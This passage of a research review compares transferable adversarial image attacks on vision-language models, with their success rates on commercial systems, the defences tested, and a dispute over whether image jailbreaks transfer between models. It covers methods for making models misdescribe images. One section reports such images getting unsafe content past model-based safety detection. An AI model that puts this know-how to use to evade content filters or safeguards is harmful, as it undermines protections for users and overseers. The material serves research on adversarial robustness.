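FOA-Attack's developers later criticized that constraint in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a patch of background with no real counterpart still has to match something, so the match may rest on an incidental similarity that exists only in the surrogate. Their revised version, IAU-FOA, gives such clusters less weight. It also varies the image's brightness and colour balance during optimization, because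 a closed model may handle colours differently from the surrogates.

In tests on 100 pairs and six commercial models, the full method succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate fell to 69.2% without any patch matching, 81.2% with the older, strict matching, and 67.5% without the variation in brightness and colour. Patch features help, as one would expect if VLMs process images as patches, but making the attack insensitive to lighting helped just as much.

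Yuan and colleagues also object to clusters because neighbouring patches have similar features, so the average of a cluster mostly repeats the coarse content already in the whole-image vector. Their FRA-Attack applies a cosine transform to the sequence of patch features and matches only the components that change quickly from patch to patch. In the pixel gradient, however, it weakens the finer components more. It multiplies each frequency component by (1 − d)ᵖ, where d runs from 0 for the coarsest pattern to 1 for the finest, on the theory that the finest patterns are the most specific to the surrogate.

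Support for that theory is mixed. Without the filter, success fell from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but on Gemini 3 Flash it rose from 50.8% to 53.1%.

### O-Attack and agreement between surrogates

All of the attacks described so far compare features from the encoder's last layer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that relying on the last layer encourages overfitting. Their method, O-Attack, matches features from a range of late layers, which they selected using CKA. It also switches off random parts of each encoder at every step (dropout), so that each surrogate behaves like a family of slightly different encoders.

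The objective rewards agreement. For encoder m and crop k, let r be the similarity between the altered and target pictures, averaged over the late layers. O-Attack computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of r over all combinations of encoder and crop, and solves

minimize −μ + λσ²

An image that scores very well on one encoder and badly on another now ranks below an image with the same mean score but more even scores across encoders. A second term has the same form but replaces r with the image's similarity to the target's caption minus its similarity to the source's caption.

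Nie's group give a conditional argument for the variance penalty. Suppose the target model responds to the image as some reweighted mixture of the surrogate conditions would, and let κ measure how far the weights depart from the original ones. The target's expected similarity is then at least

μ − √κ · σ

so reducing the variance raises the guaranteed minimum. But nobody can verify the supposition for a closed model, and the group acknowledge that similar representations would not be enough to establish it.

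In their tests on six commercial models, M-Attack averaged 39.7%, a version of O-Attack with only the agreement objective 59.8%, and the full method 81.4%. Removing dropout lowered the full method's average to 71.2%, and removing the text features instead lowered it to 64.2%. The gain from text features does not necessarily contradict the finding by Zhao's group that captions made worse targets than pictures, because O-Attack always pairs captions with the target picture. This leaves less room for images that fit the words but depict nothing.

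O-Attack also depends less on its ensemble. It averaged 60.0% with a single CLIP encoder, above FOA-Attack's 46.2% with three. Encoder-only attacks therefore don't all collapse with one surrogate as FRA-Attack did, though the choice of the remaining encoder may matter too.

### Success rates on commercial models

Three teams (Nie et al., Jia et al. and Yuan et al.) used nearly the same test. They took 1,000 source pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and 1,000 target pictures from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and set the budget at 16/255. The attacked model described both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5 (at least 0.5 for Jia et al.).

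M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack all used the same three CLIP encoders. M-Attack succeeded on an average of 36.2% of pairs across ten models that Nie's group classifies as frontier commercial, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 77.1% for O-Attack.

| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
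| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |

The lead over the best earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, is smaller. This 2026 revision of M-Attack uses several crops per step and a fourth CLIP encoder, and it averaged 65.5%.

Jia's group released IAU-FOA in October 2026 and report an average of 75.0% on six commercial models. They used five surrogates: the same three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and a small VLM, InternVL3-1B. O-Attack is not among the attacks they compared it with, so the two papers can't be ranked directly. Earlier attacks that several groups measured on the same models give some idea of how far the tests agree:

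| Attack and target model | Nie and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 23.4% | 21.9% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Group's own attack, GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 44.5% | 67.2% |
| M-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| M-Attack-V2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4% | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| Group's own attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.6% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

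The measured rate for the same attack can differ by more than 13 points between groups, partly because they used different surrogates. O-Attack has the highest rates, but Nie's group also measured higher rates for M-Attack-V2. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, IAU-FOA beat M-Attack-V2 by 11 points, while O-Attack beat it by only 5. It is unclear whether IAU-FOA or O-Attack is stronger, but both newer attacks have much higher rates than the 2025 methods on GPT-5.4.

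Jia's group chose some of IAU-FOA's settings by testing them on the six commercial models, so the method was partly tuned to these targets, even though the attacker never queries them while making an image. In August 2026 the group ran it on five newer models (three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash), and the average fell to 66.7%. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison, MPCAttack, fell further, from 58.9% to 45.2%. The newer models were evidently harder for both attacks, and tuning doesn't seem to explain IAU-FOA's lead.

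### What counts as success

These tests don't report a success rate for unaltered pictures, which would show how often two unrelated descriptions are judged similar. The success rates of failed attacks can serve as a substitute. One older method averaged only 0.6% in Nie's tests, so chance matches must be rare on most models. The exception is Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Yuan's group found that attacks with rates near zero on other models succeeded on it 9% to 16% of the time. Much of FRA-Attack's 28.0% on that model may therefore be due to chance.

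An attack can count as successful even if the description retains parts of the source picture. When Nie's group altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, GPT-5.4 described three sheep looking out of a trailer, and other models put the sheep in a truck or on a boat. The judge's instructions are to emphasize the main subject and disregard small details. Success rates fall as the required similarity rises.

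O-Attack also disrupts tasks other than captioning. When Nie's group asked six commercial models questions about the original pictures, the attack cut average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. The group also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to detect unsafe images, such as violent ones. The attack cut the share detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude. An attacker can therefore get an image past a content filter just by making the model misdescribe it, without a jailbreak.

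Longer reasoning did not protect the models. O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-5.5 without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Yuan's group also found that turning reasoning on made little difference, and they suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before reasoning starts.

O-Attack's average across six commercial models fell from 81.4% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The tests by Jia's and Yuan's groups also used small images of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard input size of many CLIP encoders. People usually send chatbots much larger photographs, which a model or its software may resize in ways that disturb the perturbation.

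### Untargeted attacks at a smaller budget

Zhang and colleagues report that their untargeted attack succeeded on 81.7% of images with GPT-5.4, 80.0% with GPT-4o and 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a nominal budget of only 8/255. Any caption that doesn't fit the original picture counts as a success. The attack used three CLIP encoders (ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32) and random changes to the input during optimization.

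The method starts with a caption of the clean picture and uses CLIP to find the patches that support it. The objective then pushes the adversarial picture's features away from the caption, the clean picture's features, and the features of the patches that belong to each noun phrase. It addresses overfitting differently from O-Attack, by targeting the parts of the picture that matter for the caption. Zhang's group found these to be a more stable target than the parts a single encoder emphasizes, which vary between encoders.

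Part of the advantage may come from applying the 8/255 limit to the average change rather than to every pixel. The method allows larger changes in the patches that support the caption and smaller ones in the background. The most important pixels can therefore change by more than 8/255, which a rival attack with a uniform limit of 8/255 doesn't allow.

Comparing success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks can be very misleading. Dong and colleagues' Bard attack succeeded on 53.3% of images when Zhang's group ran it untargeted on GPT-5.4, again with three CLIP encoders. When Yuan's group ran it as a targeted attack on the same model, with twice the budget, it succeeded on none. Causing any error in GPT-5.4's reading of an image is evidently much easier than causing a specific one. O-Attack's targeted 77.2% was therefore harder to achieve than Zhang's untargeted 81.7%, even with O-Attack's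 larger budget.

### What transfer to a closed model can establish

These experiments are strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on 24 models from many developers, and it succeeded on more than 60% of pairs for every model except Seed 2.0 (49.2%). They used the target models only to evaluate finished images. A lucky match between one surrogate and one target is unlikely to explain success on so many models.

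Tests on commercial models show whether an attack works but give much less evidence about why. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the features that GPT-5.4 computes, so a failure could mean that its encoder ignored the perturbation or that later parts of the model corrected for it. If an attack succeeds, the closed model might contain a relative of CLIP, which would make the attack similar to the gray-box setting, or an unrelated encoder might have learned to represent images in a similar way. Results on open models with known encoders are more useful for distinguishing these explanations.

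The tests also cannot show that a full VLM would have made a worse surrogate. The O-Attack, IAU-FOA and FRA-Attack papers compare their methods with other feature-matching attacks, and none includes a baseline that optimizes the text output of a full VLM. Zhang's group included a full-model attack in their tests on open models but not in their tests on commercial ones.

The gap between M-Attack and O-Attack shows why an old full-model result is a poor substitute for that baseline. With the same three encoders, budget and scoring, better technique raised the average from 36.2% to 77.1%. Schaeffer's group used a fairly simple optimization in their jailbreak experiments, without the random crops, dropout or penalties for disagreement that helped here. Comparing their failures with O-Attack's success therefore mixes the effect of the surrogate with two years of improvements in optimization and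 a change of goal.

### Adversarially trained encoders as a defense

If the weakness lies in the vision encoder, a more robust encoder should help. Developers usually build one through adversarial training, which means generating adversarial images during training and teaching the network to handle them correctly. Earlier defenses retrained CLIP this way while keeping its features close to the originals, so the new encoder would work in an existing VLM. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped that restriction and trained LLaVA-style models around encoders that had already undergone large-scale adversarial training on images and text.

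Under strong attacks, their models outscored models with the earlier kind of robust encoder by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, which measures how well captions agree with human ones. Their accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher. They also found that adversarial training of a complete VLM made it worse on both clean and altered images when it had an ordinary CLIP encoder, but helped when it started with a robust one. This supports the view that the encoder is the weak point.

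However, Malik and colleagues mainly studied attackers who have the model's weights and compute gradients through the whole model. Such an attack is harder to resist than a transferred image in one respect, because the attacker can optimize against the defended model itself. But the main results are for a perturbation budget of 8/255, half that of the targeted attacks on commercial models. Tests are still needed to show how well a robust encoder would resist an image optimized on several ordinary CLIP encoders at 16/255.

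Altering the picture before the model sees it is a defence that takes less computation. Malik's group found that strong random transformations restored much of an ordinary VLM's performance when the attacker didn't know about them. Jia and colleagues tested fixed filters on transferred images and found less protection. Across six commercial models, IAU-FOA's success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression and to 58.7% with DISCO, a learned method for removing perturbations. The attack was optimised on pictures with altered brightness and colour, which probably makes its perturbations harder to remove by simple processing.

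## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of surrogate

Schaeffer's group attacked only complete VLMs, and the tests on commercial models mostly compared encoder-only attacks with each other. Zhang and colleagues ran both encoder-only and full-model attacks on the same images and against the same target models, so their results allow a direct comparison of how well the two kinds transfer. They mainly wanted to show that their own encoder-only attack beat earlier ones, and the full-model attack was one of several baselines.

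### Captions from six open models

Zhang's group used Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack to optimize the full-model images on BLIP-2, then tried them on the other models. They optimized the encoder-only images on CLIP ViT-L/14. Each kind used one surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and the same number of optimization steps.

Two older encoder-only attacks make the most useful comparison. Cui and colleagues (2023) lower the similarity between the picture's features and the text features of its description. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced VT-Attack, which works mostly on the patch tokens. It pushes each token away from its original value and from the centre of its original cluster, so that patches showing the same object stop resembling each other. A third term makes the class token less similar to the caption.

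Zhang's group had another VLM judge the captions, as in their other captioning tests. They adapted the idea from *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target model | Full-model attack, made on BLIP-2 | Cui and colleagues, made on CLIP | VT-Attack, made on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 84.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| LLaVA | 28.4 | 41.8 | 46.0 |
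| OpenFlamingo | 59.4 | 97.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8 | 24.2 | 31.4 |
| InternVL3 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 23.2 | 21.8 | 28.2 |

The two encoder-only attacks, Cui's attack and VT-Attack, succeeded clearly more often than the full-model attack on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which both use a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder like the surrogate. The full-model attack succeeded far more often on BLIP-2, but it had white-box access to that model. On Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, whose encoders match neither surrogate, the average success rates were 30.4% for VT-Attack, 24.3% for the full-model attack and 23.5% for Cui's attack.

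Transfer was also about equally poor in both directions. Images made on BLIP-2 succeeded 28.4% of the time on LLaVA, which uses a CLIP vision encoder, and images made on CLIP succeeded 26.8% and 27.6% of the time on BLIP-2.

Even these low rates probably overstate the transfer, because the captioning test has no success rate for unaltered pictures to compare them with. One of the weakest attacks in the study, designed for image classifiers, left LLaVA's captions as similar to the pictures as before, according to CLIP, but the judge still rejected 17.6% of them. Perhaps a sixth of LLaVA's ordinary captions would fail this test, in which case the full-model attack spoiled only about one caption in ten. The 59.4% on OpenFlamingo may also overstate the transfer, because OpenFlamingo mislabels more than half of unaltered pictures in a simple classification test, and an attack that achieved little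 elsewhere reached 53.4% on it.

### An exact match and a near match

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo supposedly use the same encoder as the surrogate, yet VT-Attack succeeded on nearly every image with OpenFlamingo and on fewer than half with LLaVA. A comparison with Wang and colleagues' results points to a reason other than LLaVA being more robust. They ran VT-Attack with the same 8/255 budget but generated the adversarial images on the encoder that each target model actually uses. Both groups used CLIP to score how well the target model's caption fits the clean image, reported here on a scale where an ordinary caption scores a little over 30.

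| Target model | Wang and colleagues, clean → attacked | Zhang and colleagues, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 32.0 → 17.5 | 31.9 → 19.2 |
| LLaVA | 31.9 → 20.3 | 31.5 → 30.3 |

The two groups' results agree on OpenFlamingo. On LLaVA, Wang's group measured about ten times as much damage from the same attack as Zhang's group did. The groups used different versions of LLaVA and may have computed the score with different CLIP models, but neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. A more likely cause is that CLIP ViT-L/14 comes in two versions, one for 224×224-pixel images and one for 336×336. LLaVA-1.5, which Zhang's group attacked, takes the larger images. If their surrogate was the 224-pixel version, it was similar to LLaVA's encoder but not identical, and enlarging the image may also have disrupted the perturbation.

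If so, VT-Attack's lead over the full-model attack in captioning shrinks as the target's encoder becomes less similar to the surrogate's. The lead is about 40 points when the encoders match exactly, 18 when they are closely related, and 5 to 9 when they are unrelated.

### Classification and questions about text

The encoder-only attacks do better in a second test, in which Zhang's group asked the models to sort small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". This time the group included the full-model attack on two commercial models and reported error rates for unaltered pictures. All numbers are percentages of wrong answers.

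| Target model | Unaltered | Full-model attack | Cui and colleagues | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 28.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA | 7.2 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 64.2 |
| OpenFlamingo | 54.0 | 71.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.6 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| InternVL3 | 17.2 | 45.4 | 55.2 | 61.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 13.4 | 28.0 | 42.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 12.4 | 26.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0 | 15.4 | 23.2 | 27.4 |

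The encoder-only attacks again lead by the most on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, but here they still lead on the other models. On GPT-4o, the full-model attack added 10 points to the error rate and the encoder-only attacks added 24 and 25. On Kimi-VL, the full-model attack added 15 points and VT-Attack added 40. VT-Attack tied with the full-model attack even on BLIP-2, although the full-model attack had access to all of BLIP-2's weights and VT-Attack had access only to CLIP.

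A shared encoder therefore can't account for the whole difference, but the task may account for some of it. A classifier has to identify one object, and CLIP's training on captions makes its features very useful for identifying objects, so an attack on those features directly disrupts what the task needs. A caption can lose a detail or two and still describe the picture. A change of prompt may also have weakened the full-model attack, because its loss depends on a particular question and answer. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which ones they used to make the images for this test.

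Their third test asked questions about writing in pictures, such as shop signs, and the attacks performed similarly on it. Zhang's group report an average error rate of 62.6% for the full-model attack, which would put it ahead of both Cui's attack and VT-Attack. But the eight figures in that row average 59.2%, compared with 60.8% for Cui's attack and 61.8% for VT-Attack, so the full-model attack came last of the three. The average error rate on the unaltered pictures was about 42%.

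BLIP-2 answered 88.8% of these questions wrongly before any attack, so a full-model attack on it had few right answers to change. On Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, every attack in the study raised the error rate to between 51% and 59%, including those that had almost no effect on captions. Anything that blurs small print might have the same effect, and the test has no random-noise control to rule that out.

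### When only the prompt changes

Two other studies show how closely a full-model image depends on its prompt. Wang's group tested Otter, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder, on three kinds of request and checked the answers by hand. The full-model attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on brief captions, but only 13.7% on general questions, such as whether the picture contains a pen, and 17.4% on detailed descriptions. Faint random noise scored 11.4% and 13.3% on those last two tasks, so the attack had almost no effect on them. VT-Attack scored 91.4% on brief captions, 71.5% on general questions and 82.8% on detailed descriptions.

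The drop for detailed descriptions is especially striking because that request differs from the original mainly in the length of the answer. The 81.2% suggests that Wang's group made the full-model images on Otter. If so, the images failed even though the model stayed the same.

Mei and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect on LLaVA-1.5. Images optimized on the full model to spoil captions cut its CIDEr caption score from 115.5 to 13.1. Those optimized to spoil answers to questions cut the caption score only to 58.5 or 43.8, depending on the question set. Mei and colleagues' own encoder-only attack cut it to 7.1.

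A transferred image is usually used on a new model with a new prompt. If a comparison doesn't control the prompt, some apparent failures to transfer between models may be failures to transfer between prompts. This sensitivity to the prompt seems to be a real weakness of the full-model attack, but an attacker could reduce it by optimizing over many prompts. It is also little evidence of whether two models process the same image differently.

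### Changing the encoder and keeping the attack

If the encoder-only attacks owe much of their lead to using the target's own encoder, they should lose that lead when the attacker picks a different one. Zhang's group varied the surrogate against LLaVA for the older attacks as well as their own. VT-Attack fell from 46.0% with CLIP ViT-L/14 to 28.4% with SigLIP and 19.2% with DINOv2. They also report 28.4% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, but that row matches the one for Cui's attack in every column, which looks like a copying error.

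The full-model attack from BLIP-2 also scored 28.4% on LLaVA. With SigLIP as the surrogate, VT-Attack did no better than that, and Cui's attack did worse, at 19.8%. Only the group's own method scored higher than the full-model attack. Images made with DINOv2 scored so low that the judge's normal rejections may account for their entire score.

Visible patches behave similarly. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, optimized a small square on CLIP ViT-B/16 so that any picture carrying it would look like a cake to the encoder. The patch worked on 81% of pictures with that encoder, 39% with ViT-L/14 and 21% with a SigLIP encoder. An ordinary picture of a cake, pasted on the same way, fooled the last two encoders 17% and 15% of the time.

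Mei's group made adversarial images using only a vision encoder and tested them on VLMs less closely related to that encoder. The encoders were the standard CLIP ViT-L/14 and two versions of it, TeCoA and FARE, that other researchers had adversarially trained for robustness. The table gives CIDEr scores for the target models' captions, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for LLaVA and 16/255 for the other models.

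| Surrogate encoder | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 3.7 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made with an ordinary CLIP encoder ruined LLaVA's captions, but they lowered the quality of mPLUG-Owl2's and Qwen-VL's by only about 5%, even with twice the budget. Leaving the language model out of the loss therefore isn't enough to make an image transfer. Images made with hardened encoders worked less well on LLaVA, whose encoder no longer matched the surrogate, and much better on the other models. Mei and colleagues suggest that a hardened encoder doesn't respond to superficial noise, so the attack has to make larger changes to the features, and these also disturb other encoders.

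TeCoA and FARE have the same architecture as CLIP, and the attack was the same, so the change of weights alone lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 55.2 to 8.9. The choice of encoder can evidently matter as much as the choice between an encoder and a full model. A single full-model attack on BLIP-2 and a single encoder are therefore weak evidence about either kind of surrogate.

Mei's group also tried the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL as surrogates. The images worked on the model that each encoder came from, where caption scores fell to 9.1 and 19.3, but scores on every other model tested stayed close to normal. The group suspects that these encoders became too specialized during training inside a VLM. That may be right, but images made with ordinary CLIP encoders barely affected these two models either, so a mismatch between encoders would explain the results just as well. In both explanations,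 the images failed to transfer in much the same way as full-model images do, even though no language model was involved in making them.

### What differed besides the language model

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues changes several things at once, including the encoder. Two of the other open target models use some version of CLIP ViT-L/14, and none uses BLIP-2's EVA-CLIP. The encoder-only attacks therefore had two targets with encoders similar to their surrogate, while the full-model attack had none besides BLIP-2 itself. Including MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share BLIP-2's encoder, would have given the full-model attack the same advantage.

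BLIP-2 is also an unusual surrogate because its projector, the Q-Former, picks out the image features most relevant to the text, whereas LLaVA's projector passes on every patch. Gradients through the Q-Former mostly reflect the features it selects, and those features may matter little in a model with a different projector. These results don't show whether a full-model attack on LLaVA would transfer better or worse.

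The two attacks also have different objectives. The full-model attack makes one correct caption unlikely, and a reworded caption or one wrong important word can be enough to satisfy that loss. VT-Attack's objective is to move all the patch features as far as possible, regardless of the effect on the text. Some of its advantage may come from this broader objective rather than from the absence of a language model. A full-model attack could have a similarly broad objective if it disturbed the language model's internal representations of the image.

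### The experiment that would separate the causes

A matched experiment would use one VLM, such as LLaVA, to make two images, one by attacking the whole model and the other by attacking only its encoder. The researchers would keep everything else equal, including the random crops, and test both images on other VLMs. Any difference in transfer would then have to come from the direction in which each attack pushes the features.

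Mei and colleagues did the first half. They attacked LLaVA-1.5 both ways and measured the damage to LLaVA-1.5 itself:

| Attack on LLaVA-1.5 | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | Questions about text (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| Full model, standard attack | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Full model, Schlarmann and Hein | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Encoder only, Mei and colleagues | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 |

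The encoder-only attack beat a standard full-model attack on captions, and the more thorough full-model attack from Schlarmann and Hein beat both. A full-model attack is therefore at least as strong on the surrogate itself if the attacker uses enough computation. A weak attack can't explain poor transfer in this case, but Mei's group did not test the full-model images on any other VLM.

They came even closer to the matched experiment by adding a second loss, on the hidden states of LLaVA's language model, to their encoder loss. With a budget of 4/255, the CIDEr score went from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k. The combined attack took nearly four times as long. Sending the gradient through the language model made almost no difference on LLaVA, and these results don't show whether it would have helped or hurt on a different model.

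Neither VT-Attack nor the patch study compares how well the two kinds of surrogate transfer to an unfamiliar encoder. Wang and colleagues compared encoder-only images with a full-model attack, but they made the encoder-only images on each target's own encoder. Iablochnikov and Rogachev optimized their patches on CLIP-type encoders and used LLaVA-1.5 only to test them.

The Prismatic models from Schaeffer's experiments would suit the second half well, because many of them share a CLIP encoder. If the encoder-only image works on the models that share this encoder and the full-model image doesn't, the full-model image must have overfitted to its projector or language model. If both images work on these models but neither works on models with other encoders, the mismatch between encoders is the main obstacle and the language model plays only a minor part in the attack.

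The researchers could also vary the language model's influence gradually, with an objective such as

J = (1 − w) · J(features) + w · J(text)

where w runs from 0, a pure encoder-only attack, to 1, a pure full-model attack. They would need to put the two losses on a comparable scale first. If transfer fell steadily as w rose, that would be good evidence that the text loss itself does the harm. A further image, optimized on the visual tokens just after the projector, would show how much of the harm comes from the projector and how much from the language model.

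The goal would have to be a false description, since jailbreaks have no obvious encoder-only counterpart.

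## Whether the two kinds of attack are judged by the same standard

The best-known failures to transfer in this literature are jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues made using complete VLMs, while the best-known successes are images that groups such as Nie and colleagues made using CLIP encoders to produce false descriptions. These results differ in the attack's goal and usually in the scoring rule, not only in the surrogate.

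### Surrogates and goals

Shayegani and colleagues (2023) tried feature matching for jailbreaks, but Schaeffer's group found no result in that work on whether the attack transfers between models. Niu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* that jailbreaks made on complete VLMs do transfer, but Schaeffer's group disputes this.

| | Image jailbreak | Description attack |
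|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | Shayegani and colleagues: transfer unknown | Zhao and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues: transfer to many models, most of it recent |
| Complete VLM | Schaeffer and colleagues, Rando and colleagues: little or none; Lin and colleagues: some, with many tries per request; Niu and colleagues: transfer, disputed | Zhang and colleagues, using Schlarmann and Hein's attack: weak transfer from BLIP-2 |

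There is substantial evidence for only two of the four combinations of surrogate and goal: encoder-only description attacks and full-model jailbreaks. These two differ in both surrogate and goal. The evidence for full-model description attacks comes from an untargeted attack on a single surrogate, BLIP-2, and there is no transfer result for encoder-only jailbreaks.

The older literature has the same gaps. Schaeffer's group lists 18 earlier studies of attacks on VLMs and marks transfer as successful in four. Three of the four were at least partly about making a model misdescribe or misclassify a picture, and the fourth, Niu's, was purely about jailbreaks. Four other studies failed to get transfer, two had mixed results, and Schaeffer's group found no transfer result for the remaining eight.

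Some full-model attacks fit neither category. Bailey's group tried to make a VLM produce an exact sentence, which is neither describing a picture nor complying with a harmful request. The group's failure adds to the poor record of full-model attacks but doesn't show how such attacks would do at an easier task.

### Why a jailbreak demands more than a false description

In a targeted description attack, the attacker already has the target picture, which any competent VLM would describe as the attacker wants. The task is to give a different picture similar features without changing any pixel too much. If that succeeds in the attacked model's encoder, the projector and language model only need to work normally. The better they describe the features they receive, the more closely the answer matches the false content.

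A jailbreak has no such ready-made solution, because an ordinary photograph of a bus or a cat doesn't make a VLM comply with a harmful request. The attack leaves the text of the request unchanged, so the image has to change how the language model treats it. The attacker must find image features that have this effect, and features that work on one language model may not work on another.

Schaeffer's group jailbroke every surrogate quickly, so jailbreaks are not hard in general. The target models were not heavily defended either. None of the open VLMs in the group's overview had received safety training as a VLM, and the group notes that building a VLM can accidentally remove safety training from the language model inside it. Strong refusals therefore can't be the whole reason the images failed on other models. If the goal made transfer harder, that is probably because different language models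 don't share the same weaknesses.

Two other conditions differed between the jailbreak and description experiments. Each of Schaeffer's jailbreak images had to work for many different requests, which was harder than conveying the content of one target picture, as each of Nie's images had to do. But the jailbreak images could look like anything, which made them easier to produce, while Nie's group had to keep its changes within a perturbation budget. Nobody has measured how far these differences offset each other.

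### The dispute over Niu and colleagues' jailbreaks

Niu's group optimized images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 together and reported that the images jailbroke four other open VLMs: MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. They used AdvBench, one of the datasets Schaeffer's group used, so the choice of requests doesn't explain why the two groups' results disagree. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they aren't sure of the cause, but they offer several conjectures, mostly about scoring.

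Niu's group reports counting an answer as a success unless it began with a refusal from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry". An image that makes a VLM write gibberish passes this test but would get a low score from Schaeffer's group.

Niu's group also counted three types of response as successes and focused on the total. In the first, the VLM produces harmful content that directly answers the request. The other two are much weaker. In one, the answer is partly about the request and partly about a harmful picture, and in the other, the VLM only repeats or rewords the request. Some of the images started as harmful pictures, such as a grenade, which the group paired with a related request, so a VLM that simply mentioned the grenade could count as jailbroken.

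The most serious objection is that Niu's group did not report how often the VLMs refused without an attack. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer's group measured on their own VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, with no attack. The refusal list is the more lenient rule, so the rate without an attack would probably be at least as high under it. Many of the differences between Niu's experimental conditions were also only about five points, less than the variation Schaeffer's group saw from random sampling alone.

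Schaeffer's group also checked an example that Niu's group had presented as strong evidence of transfer, in which LLaVA wrote a fake news story about a political candidate. They gave LLaVA the same request without any image, and it wrote a nearly identical story.

Without a baseline, there is no way to tell how much of the reported success came from the images. Still, one bad example doesn't refute a whole set of results, and the 25% comparison involves different VLMs and scoring rules. The images may account for some of the success, at least between closely related models such as MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, where Qi's group also found transfer.

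### How similar is similar enough

Some encoder-only results are open to the same objections. Gibberish also counts as a success in the untargeted captioning test that Zhang and colleagues used. Targeted tests are stricter, but their results depend on the similarity threshold.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, a targeted encoder-only method that matches features from several layers and starts with a coarse version of the target picture before adding detail. The paper reports results at five thresholds. Apart from the extra thresholds, the scoring is the same as in the tests by Nie's group. The table gives success rates on GPT-4o, in percent.

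| Attack | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| MPCAttack | 87.9 | 70.9 | 61.3 | 38.3 | 11.0 |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |

M-Attack works on two thirds of the pictures by the usual standard and on 6.4% by the strictest, which requires a score of 0.9. The judge's instructions define 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 1.0 as nearly identical in meaning. An attack therefore meets the usual standard if it conveys the main subject, but meets the strictest only if the two descriptions are close to paraphrases. Even a perfect attack might often miss 0.9, since two accurate descriptions of one picture can mention different details. Interpreting the 6.4% would require knowing how often two descriptions of the unaltered target picture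 score that high.

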